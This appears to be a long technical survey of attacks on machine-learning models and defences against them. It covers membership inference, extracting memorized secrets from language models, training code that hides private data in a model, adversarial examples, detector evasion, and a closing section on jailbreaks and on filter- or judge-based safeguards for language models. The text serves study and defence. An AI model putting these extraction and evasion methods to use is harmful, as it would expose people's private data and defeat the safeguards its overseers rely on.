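Shokri and colleagues looked for signs of membership in a classifier's probabilities, which are often more extreme for training examples than for new ones. They measured the uncertainty of an answer as

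−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n,

where n is the number of classes. The result is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally likely. An answer of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) has an uncertainty of 0.14, and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has an uncertainty of 0.82. The first is more typical of a training example, but what counts as suspiciously low depends on the model and the class. The attack therefore learns the difference from examples:

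1. Collect or generate records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on some of these records, using the same kind of model or the same commercial service as the target.
3. Send each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of new ones, and label its answers "in" or "out".
4. For each class, train an attack classifier to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
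5. Send the record in question to the target, and give the target's answer to the attack classifier.

A shadow model resembles the surrogates in evasion attacks, but the attacker uses it to learn how models of this type respond to their own training data. An attacker who has no records like the training data can generate them by starting with a random record, changing a few features at a time, and keeping the changes that raise the target's confidence in some class. This method took 156 queries per record for shopping data, but Shokri and colleagues warn that it may fail for high-resolution images.

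Half of the records used to test the membership inference attack were members, meaning they were in the network's training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Against a convolutional network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, the attack had a median precision of 71%, meaning that 71% of the images it classified as members were members. Against a network trained on 29,540 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median precision was 97%. The attack found almost all the members in both cases. However, these were weak networks, with only 60% and 20% accuracy on new images, respectively.

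The researchers also had Google and Amazon train models on 10,000 shopping records, each listing which of 600 products a customer had bought. The models sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The attack's median precision was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's with default settings. When the attacker had no data except synthetic records, overall precision against Google's model was still 90%, but the attack found only 53% of the training records.

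The next table covers models that Google trained on different data.

| Data (number of classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (2) | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Shopping (2) | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping (20) | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping (100) | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Visited locations (30) | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
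| Hospital stays (100) | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The attack did little better than guessing when the model was almost as accurate on new records as on training records. Overfitting is therefore a major cause of the leak, but not the only one. The location model and the 100-class shopping model were overfitted to about the same degree, yet the attack's precision was 26 percentage points higher on the shopping model. One of Amazon's shopping models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less. Shokri and colleagues attribute such differences to the type of model and the number of classes, since a model with more classes returns more probabilities, which give the attacker more information.

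They then tried some defences on a network they had trained on shopping records. Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place lowered the attack's accuracy only from 92% to 89%. Returning just the label lowered it to 66%, but an attacker could do about as well by guessing "member" whenever the network labelled a record correctly. The network labelled 66% of new records correctly. If it labelled all its training records correctly, this rule would be right about all members and 34% of non-members, or 67% overall with equal numbers of each.

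Penalizing large weights during training worked better. A moderate penalty reduced the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the network's test accuracy from 66% to 72%, because it also reduced overfitting. A penalty ten times as strong made the attack almost useless, at 53%, but test accuracy fell to 63%.

### Training code that hides the data in the model

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) considered a company that runs someone else's training code on private data. The code runs on a secure computer with no outside connection, so the code's author can get the data out only through the finished model.

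Malicious training code can hide a company's training data in the model it produces. If the company publishes the weights, the code can store the data in their lowest bits or in their signs. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents this way with no loss of accuracy. If the company allows only queries, the code can add made-up images to the training set and store the data in their labels. To hide the bits 1, 0, 1 in a gender classifier, for example, it could label three random images "female", "male" and "female". Whoever wrote the code later submits the same images and reads the bits from the labels the model returns. Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete faces from a gender classifier with this method.

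Like a backdoor, this attack leaves the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs intact. It proves that networks have plenty of spare capacity to store private data, but not that they would store it when trained honestly.

### A social security number in five megabytes of news

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that a network can store secrets from its training data even when nobody designed the training to make it do so. They trained a two-layer LSTM with about 600,000 parameters to predict the next character in text. The training data were 5 MB of financial news and one added sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120". They stopped training when the loss on separate validation text was lowest, the usual precaution against training for too long.

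The researchers then typed the start of the sentence with the first few digits of the number and let the network continue. Given "078-", the network produced the rest of the number, even when they took the most likely character at each step. Two to four digits were enough every time they repeated the experiment.

The network had not simply stored the whole text. In a related test, the researchers rounded every weight to one of 256 values, which reduced the network to about 0.6 MB. The news text took up 1.7 MB even when compressed, yet they could still extract a number they had inserted.

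### Exposure

A high probability doesn't prove memorization, because a language model gives common phrases a high probability whether or not they were in its training text. Carlini and colleagues therefore insert a canary, a sentence containing a random secret, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, they compare its probability with those of the same sentence containing other numbers. The canary's rank is its position in the list, with the most probable sentence first, and

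exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

A nine-digit secret has a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try.

The canary 281265017 ranked first. The LSTM made it about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by a single digit.

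Ranking every candidate is slow, so the researchers usually score a sample, fit a smooth curve to the scores and estimate what share of all candidates would score better than the canary. These estimates can exceed the true maximum when the canary scores far better than the rest.

### Extracting secrets from the Enron emails

A high exposure means the secret is near the top of the list, but an attacker still has to find it. Trying all 10¹⁶ possible credit card numbers would take about 4,100 years on one graphics processor. Choosing the most likely digit at each step is fast but can miss the number that is most likely overall.

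Suppose a secret has two letters, each "a" or "b". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 as the first letter. After "a", both letters are equally likely, but after "b", the probability of "a" is 0.9. Choosing the most likely first letter leads to "aa" or "ab", each with a probability of 0.30. The most likely secret is "ba", with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Carlini and colleagues treat finding the most probable text as a shortest-path search. Each letter adds a length of −log₂ of its probability, and the search always extends the partial text with the shortest total length. In an example with two-letter texts, it starts with "a" (0.74), which leads to "aa" and "ab" (1.74 each). It then extends "b" (1.32) to "ba" (1.47) and stops, because no shorter option remains. For a nine-digit canary, this search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

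The researchers tested whether they could recover secrets that nobody had planted, using staff emails from the energy company Enron that US regulators had published during an investigation. They trained a separate LSTM on the messages of each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. Of the ten numbers they report on, the search recovered two credit card numbers and one social security number within a few hours. The two credit card numbers had estimated exposures of 48 and 52 bits, close to the maximum of about 53 for 16 digits.

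An outside attacker would find this harder, because the search requires the network's probabilities and many products show only the most likely text. The attacker also has to know the secret's format and the words around it.

### The test on Smart Compose

A later version of the paper adds a test on Smart Compose, Google's email feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Its model was an LSTM trained on the messages of millions of users, so a phrase memorized from one person's email could appear as a suggestion in a stranger's.

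The researchers inserted canaries of five or seven random words between 1 and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only about 10 bits, far too low for the search to recover the canaries. The large amount of other text probably helped, because the model was trained on each canary much less often than a small model that goes through its data many times. Google could use the results to decide how many unique phrases to allow in the training data and how much protective noise to add.

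### Memorization begins before overtraining

Shokri and colleagues had linked leaks to overfitting, but Carlini and colleagues found that stopping training early would not have prevented memorization in their LSTM. When they trained it on only 5% of the news text, the loss on new text fell until the tenth pass through the data and then rose, the usual sign of overfitting. The canary's exposure had already peaked by the tenth pass, and it declined slightly afterwards. In another run on 10% of the text, exposure was 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three.

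This is consistent with the results on membership, because overtraining shows up in the average loss over many examples, and a single memorized sentence hardly changes that average. Two common remedies for overfitting, penalizing large weights and randomly switching off units during training, did not reduce exposure either.

Other training choices mattered more. In networks with 200 LSTM units per layer, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 increased exposure from 9.0 to 32.5 bits, although accuracy was almost the same.

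Convolutional networks also memorized secrets from their training data. LSTMs and similar recurrent networks had exposures of 35 to 38 bits, while convolutional networks of the same size, about 620,000 parameters, had exposures of 18 to 24 bits. The convolutional networks were also worse at predicting text, so the comparison doesn't show that convolution itself protects secrets.

### Differentially private training

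The only defence that removed the leak completely in these tests was differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the finished model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, had adapted it to deep networks. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two data sets d and d′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible trained models. With a small ε, training is almost as likely to produce a given model without Maria's record as with it. The term δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails.

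The differential privacy guarantee applies to every attack on the model, including those not yet invented. Suppose an attacker initially considers a record equally likely to be in or out of the training data. Ignoring δ, no membership attack can then be right with probability greater than e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 62% for ε = 0.5, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8, so ε = 8 guarantees very little protection in the worst case.

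Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a random group of L examples and compute the gradient for each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
4. Update the weights with the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

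With C = 4, for example, the gradient (6, 8), whose length is 10, becomes (2.4, 3.2). If σ = 4, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 16, four times the largest contribution any one example can make. Dividing by the group size of 600 reduces that standard deviation to about 0.027. A pattern that many examples share adds up across the group and remains detectable, while the noise hides a detail from one record.

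Abadi and colleagues also found a more exact way to calculate the total privacy loss. For 10,000 training steps that each used 1% of the data, with σ = 4, they could prove ε = 1.26, compared with ε = 9.34 using the best earlier method.

The table shows the cost in accuracy. The LSTM results come from Carlini and colleagues, and a lower loss is better.

| Task | ε | Private training | Ordinary training |
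|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, accuracy | 0.5 / 2 / 8 | 90% / 95% / 97% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy | 2 / 4 / 8 | 67% / 70% / 73% | about 80% |
| News text (LSTM), loss | 0.65 / 1.21 / 5.26 | 1.69 / 1.59 / 1.41 | 1.17 |

The CIFAR-10 figures understate the difficulty of private training, because Abadi and colleagues trained only the fully connected layers privately. They had first trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public.

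Differentially private training reduced the canary's exposure in the LSTM from 31.0 bits to between 1.1 and 3.2. *The Secret Sharer* reports that the most accurate private model had only 10% higher loss than the ordinary one, while the model with ε = 5.26 had about 20% higher loss. Private training also took 10 to 100 times as long. The most accurate private model had an ε of a billion, which provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, but clipping gradients and adding a tiny amount of noise still stopped the extraction.

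The guarantee in these experiments covers one record, not one person. If a face recognition network trains on seven photographs of someone, a guarantee of ε = 2 for each photograph weakens to ε = 14 for all seven. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues later trained language models with a guarantee that covers all of a user's data. *Improving Deep Learning with Differential Privacy using Gradient Encoding and Denoising* (2020) calls the resulting loss of accuracy acceptable.

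Private training of image classifiers also improved. In *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Stevens, Ngong and colleagues (2022) clipped each layer's inputs and the gradients flowing back into it, instead of the final gradient for each example. They reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 0.07, slightly above the 2016 network trained without privacy protection, but only 74% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 3.64.

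### Extraction from large language models

The attack on LSTMs led directly to attacks on large language models. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and a larger team generated hundreds of thousands of text samples with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that seemed likely to be memorized, partly by the probability the model assigned to them. About 600 were exact copies of training text, and some contained names and phone numbers. Unlike the LSTM attack, this one did not require knowing a secret's format in advance.

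Later studies found more memorization when the model was larger, when the text occurred more often in the training data, and when the attacker supplied a longer opening passage. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published, had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Copies and quotations of a famous book are common online, so this result is weak evidence of how well such a model retains a secret that occurs only once.

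### Why membership inference became harder to test

Shokri and colleagues split each data set at random, so the records used for training (members) and those left out (non-members) differed only in membership. Outsiders can rarely do this with a large language model, because they don't know exactly what was in its training data. Some researchers used older web pages as members and pages from after training ended as non-members. An attack can then succeed by recognizing recent names and dates. In 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that methods which never used the model could beat published attacks on such tests.

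When Michael Duan and colleagues compared members and non-members from the same sources that year, most attacks did barely better than guessing. A large model typically goes through most of its data only about once, which leaves a weaker trace than the 100 passes Shokri and colleagues allowed for their CIFAR networks. Membership is also harder to define for text, since a passage outside the training data may be nearly identical to one inside it.

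Shadow models would allow a stronger attack, but few researchers can afford to train many large language models. Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained them in 2025 for models of up to a billion parameters. Their attack worked better than guessing but had limited success under realistic conditions.

### Canaries in 2026

Canaries avoid the problem of unknown training data, because the tester chooses the secret at random and knows how often it occurs. Google's report on its language model PaLM 2 included a canary test. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used the same exposure formula as the LSTM work.

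Researchers trained existing models further on a task such as rewriting a rough email in a formal style. Each canary email ended with a four-digit code, which gives 10,000 candidates and a maximum exposure of 13.3 bits. If the rough draft contained the code, the model learned to copy it and usually could not recall it once it was removed, even after many repetitions. If the draft left the code out, the model had to learn to produce it from the rest of the email, and recall could become reliable. A test in which the code is always visible could make a model look safer than it is.

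A canary's exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. When Qwen3-1.7B trained on a mixture of canaries that occurred between 2 and 64 times, even those that occurred twice had clearly raised exposure, but when every canary occurred twice, exposure stayed at the level expected by chance. Canaries near the end of training also left a stronger trace than earlier ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that low risk in one test is not enough evidence of low risk in another.

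The Smart Compose test also used canaries with very different frequencies. If the same effect occurs in LSTMs, it would have made the rarest canaries look more memorized than they would have been alone, so it can't explain their negligible exposure. The effect of timing is harder to rule out, because a real secret might occur later in training than the canaries did.

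## Defences against adversarial inputs and how they held up

Testing a defence against evasion means measuring how much an attacker must change an input to fool the network. Carlini and Wagner distinguish two ways to do this. One is to prove that no change below a certain size works, and the other is to show, with a successful attack, that a change of a certain size does. Proofs for deep networks were hard to obtain, so most researchers tested their defences with attacks, and a weak attack could make a defence look stronger than it was.

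### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 was too slow for this. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method instead and minimized

½ · J(x, y) + ½ · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y).

The first term is the loss on the original image and the second is the loss on the altered one. The altered images change throughout training because the gradient depends on the current weights.

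On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also lowered the error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% for a network of the same size. Training with random noise of up to the same size gave little protection, and those networks still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial digits.

When the new network misread an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. More seriously, the researchers tested it with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Later experiments showed that, when large changes are allowed, a network can learn to handle the narrow set of images this attack produces and still have no resistance to an attack that takes many steps.

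The surrogate experiments by Papernot and colleagues gave another reason to doubt adversarial training. They trained a digit classifier on one-step examples with ε = 0.15, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples computed on the classifier itself fooled it 10% of the time, compared with 39% for examples computed on a surrogate. An attacker who knows less should not do better, so the training had evidently made the classifier's own gradients misleading. When they trained with ε = 0.3, the gap almost disappeared, with rates of 0.9% and 1.3%, but they again used only the one-step attack.

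### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial examples. They adapted distillation by giving the teacher and the student the same design. The method adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/T),

where zᵢ is the score for class i. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

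1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Replace each training label with the probabilities this network gives. A handwritten 7 that resembles a 1 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on these soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Defensive distillation trains a network on soft labels, which the researchers expected to discourage overconfidence and make the network's output vary more smoothly around each training image. In their tests, it cut the success rate of the saliency-map attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

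The same month, Carlini and Wagner broke this defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified the saliency-map attack by shrinking the scores before the softmax function and making two other small changes. The modified attack made the network assign the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of MNIST digits, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

### Gradient masking

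Distillation hid the gradient without removing the errors. To give a confident answer at a temperature of 100, a network needs scores about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the scores for each image and found an average of 482 in a distilled network, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary one. When the temperature is set back to 1, scores this large push the top probability so close to 1 that computers usually round the gradient to zero.

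For example, the four-pixel stop-sign classifier has a score of 0.4 and a derivative of −1.20 for the first pixel. If all its weights become 100 times larger, the score rises to 40 and the derivative shrinks to about −10⁻¹⁵, so a gradient attack has almost no gradient to follow. But lowering the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.3 still changes the label, because the score falls to −20.

An attacker who relies on the gradient changes an image in the direction that increases the network's loss. In what researchers call gradient masking, a defence makes the loss nearly flat around the original image, so the attacker can't easily use the gradient to find that direction. The loss still rises sharply a short distance away, and an attacker who learns the direction some other way can still fool the network.

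Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack uses the network's raw scores (logits) instead of its output probabilities, and it succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. The distillation temperature had no effect on how much the attack had to change an image. They describe the benefit of distillation as marginal, which fits their MNIST results, where the average L2 change needed rose from 1.76 without distillation to 2.2 with it. On CIFAR-10 the increase was proportionally larger, from 0.33 to 0.60.

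Papernot and colleagues defeated their own defence, defensive distillation, with examples transferred from an undistilled surrogate, which worked at every temperature they tested. Carlini and Wagner also transferred examples from an undistilled network, but these had to fool that network by a wider margin than usual. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced an attack that uses only the target's final labels, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. In May 2017, *Extending Defensive Distillation* acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised version.

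Dividing the scores by the temperature should have made the fast gradient sign method work again, but distillation still stopped it, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, some tested for statistical differences between natural and altered images, and some blurred the input before classifying it.

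Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial inputs against attackers who were unaware of the detector, knew everything about it, or knew how the defender had trained it but did not have the detector itself. Six performed much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker was unaware of them. Against attacks designed for each detector, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as MNIST digits.

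One detector, by Zhitao Gong and colleagues, was a separate network that caught 98% of ordinary adversarial digits. To fool it and the classifier together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with an extra class for "adversarial", whose score was

(D(x) + 1) · (the highest ordinary class score).

An attacker can combine the classifier and the detector into one function by adding an extra class for detected images. The detector's output, D(x), is positive when it flags an image, and the extra class's score is the highest ordinary score multiplied by 1 + D(x). If the highest ordinary score is 8, the extra class scores 12 and wins when D(x) is 0.5, but scores only 4 when D(x) is −0.5. Any image that gets an ordinary label has therefore passed the detector, so the attacker can run a standard targeted attack on the combined function. This attack always succeeded, with an average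 L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network.

The same kind of detector did badly on CIFAR-10 even without a special attack. To catch 70% of adversarial images, it had to reject 40% of natural ones. Carlini and Wagner therefore warned against testing a defence only on MNIST.

### Seven of nine defences at one conference

Within a year, defenders were routinely testing against strong iterated attacks, and several reported good results. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as withstanding an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

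Some defences included a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and so does 0.67, so a small change usually has no effect. The new attack ran the network with the real encoding but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. These gradients were slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

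Other defences changed the image or the network at random, so that a gradient computed for one random choice was wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues got around this by averaging the gradient over many random choices, the method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. A third group of defences passed the image through a long chain of computations in which gradients vanished or exploded. One way around this was to rewrite the attacker's problem in variables that avoid the chain.

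| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or reassembling the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack that accounts for many random choices as computationally impossible. The attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces a digit with the nearest one an image generator can produce, succeeded only partly. Defense-GAN still classified 55% of attacked digits correctly.

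Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is hiding gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks through a surrogate work better than attacks on the network itself.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Allowing much larger changes does not raise the success rate, or unlimited changes do not raise it to 100%.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy under its own direct attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another network. This gap, whose significance went unrecognized in the paper, was a sign that the defence was hindering the direct attack more than it was making the network robust.

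The main recommendation was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester must design a new attack. Defenders are at a disadvantage because one successful attack refutes a claim of security that no number of failed attacks could prove.

### Training against a stronger attack

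The two defences that did not rely on obscured gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger was the method of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who stated the goal as

minimize over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that increases the loss most. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

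For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign formula finds the most damaging allowed change to the input exactly. In a three-pixel example, changes of up to 0.1 per pixel lower the classifier's score from 0.5 to 0.1. The drop is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training on the worst-case score favours weights that separate the classes while keeping that sum small.

A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent from a random starting point. They trained the network on the resulting images alone. To see whether the attack was missing much worse changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The restarts reached many different adversarial examples with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much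 better. Their experiments are evidence about the attacks they tried, but don't prove anything about all possible attacks.

| Test | MNIST, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest direct attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

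The figures are the networks' accuracy. With ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, about eight percentage points more than with adversarial training. Adversarial training also took roughly eight times as much computation, because it ran seven attack steps before each update of the weights.

Larger networks did better when trained against this attack. A very small one gave every digit the same label, although it could learn the task with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary, because it must keep a whole region around each image on the correct side.

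Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of adversarial training, and they found no sign of hidden gradients. However, they noted that the method was difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet, and that training against L-infinity changes gave only limited protection against changes measured by other norms.

### What a certificate promises

Athalye and colleagues left out two defences from the same conference because they were certified, meaning that they came with proofs that no permitted change to a given image could alter the network's label. The calculation of the best L-infinity attack on the three-pixel classifier is such a proof, because it shows that no change of less than 0.125 per pixel can flip the label.

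One approach for deep networks calculates the range of values each unit can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges are safe but often too pessimistic. Suppose a network's score is 0.1 + a − b, where units a and b both equal the same pixel, so the score is always 0.1. If the pixel's value is 0.5 and may change by 0.1, each unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A method that treats the units separately must allow for a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, which gives a score of −0.1, so it can't certify the label even though no attack exists.

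Early certificates of robustness covered only small networks and small changes to the input. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could raise their MNIST network's error rate above 35%. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter lowered this limit to 5.8% with a convolutional network. Mądry's network was tested against changes three times as large, but its robustness was not proven.

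In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet classifiers with randomized smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 norm below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this distance is 0.64. Because the method estimates p from a sample, each certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

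Cohen's classifier was correct and certified on 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over 150,528 input values, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level. The certificate applies only to the stated norm, so it does not cover a sticker or a shifted image. A network can have a valid certificate for a wrong label, since the proof covers only whether the label can change.

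### Why defences for text came later

Defences developed for images were hard to transfer to text. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a test in which defensive distillation made text-processing networks little or no more robust.

Adversarial training needs a strong attack that is fast enough to run at every training step. A few gradient steps are enough for images, but the synonym attack on film reviews could take thousands of queries per review. Its inventors retrained their network on adversarial reviews and found no improvement. In 2016 Takeru Miyato and colleagues avoided searching for word substitutions by adding small perturbations to the word embeddings in an LSTM. This made training practical and improved accuracy on ordinary reviews, but the perturbed points did not correspond to words, and they did not propose the method as a defence.

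Defenders also had no agreed limit on what an attacker could change. Researchers could certify a text model's robustness once they fixed a list of allowed substitutes for each word. Robin Jia and colleagues did this in 2019 and certified about 75% accuracy on film reviews, whereas the synonym attack left an ordinary model with 8%. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutes, not misspellings or added sentences.

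In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini suggested that text might be easier to defend than images, because an attacker can change it in far fewer ways. But he thought text defences were much harder to evaluate. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and doubted anyone could do this for a language model.

### How far image defences have come

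The standard test is still CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that makes results easier to compare. By the end of that year, the best accuracy under attack had risen from Mądry's 46% to about 66%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under attack and about 94% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99%.

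Progress has thus slowed but not stopped. In his talk, given about four years after AutoAttack appeared, Carlini described the results since 2020 as a plateau despite some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. He also showed that weak testing had persisted. A defence published at a leading security conference had 92% accuracy on ordinary images, and the inventors' own attack raised it to 100% on the images he tested, which meant the attack was moving in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

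Scaling up improves robustness but takes a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grew with network size and the amount of training data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90%. They judged that scaling alone could not practically take it far beyond their own result. People also seemed to reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes had made the original subject unrecognizable, so perfect accuracy on this test may be the wrong goal.

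These results concern networks trained specifically to resist attack. Making a model larger and more capable for other purposes has not made it similarly resistant. Zhang and colleagues, who fooled several commercial vision-language models in 2026, call visual robustness a largely unsolved problem.

### Has the field made progress?

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have moved on to harder problems without solving the easy ones. The group includes Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke many of the early defences. They point out that the image problem was at least well defined. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, success meant a wrong label, and anyone could measure accuracy on a public set of images.

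The main comparison is with jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. That judge can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is also perfectly safe by this measure, so a fair test must also measure usefulness, which is hard to define too.

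Attacks on image classifiers were limited to small perturbations because the correct label depended on the original picture. With language models, a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so any text counts as a possible attack. Gradient methods search this space poorly, and people still find stronger attacks by hand. Defenders therefore can't train against a reliable worst-case attack the way Mądry and colleagues did for images. Companies also update commercial models without notice, which prevents others from repeating a test.

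Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views, one of which is that the new problems are harder because they are finally the right ones. On this view, small perturbations were always a simplified stand-in for real attacks, and researchers could invent similar limits for prompts but have chosen to study realistic attackers instead. This is a good reason to study jailbreaks, but it doesn't make the results easier to measure.

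Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image classification errors, because a classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never apply that label to a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Some researchers try to prevent those answers by detecting signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions, and that detectors of adversarial images relied on similar ideas and failed.

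A third position is that companies need only make failures rare, by surrounding a model with filters and other safeguards. Some evidence supports this. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a model guarded by such filters without finding a single method that worked on most of the forbidden questions. Rando and colleagues accept that these systems protect users, but warn that their complexity and secrecy keep outsiders from testing them properly.

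Some researchers see progress in the fact that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest ones. Many early image defences likewise stopped every published attack but failed against the first one designed for them. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy under strong attacks rose from 46% to 74%, and researchers could measure the gain because they had agreed on a precise problem. Rando and colleagues recommend isolating similarly precise problems for language models when the aim is scientific understanding. They still see value in demonstrating attacks on less well-defined problems when the possible harm is clear and immediate.
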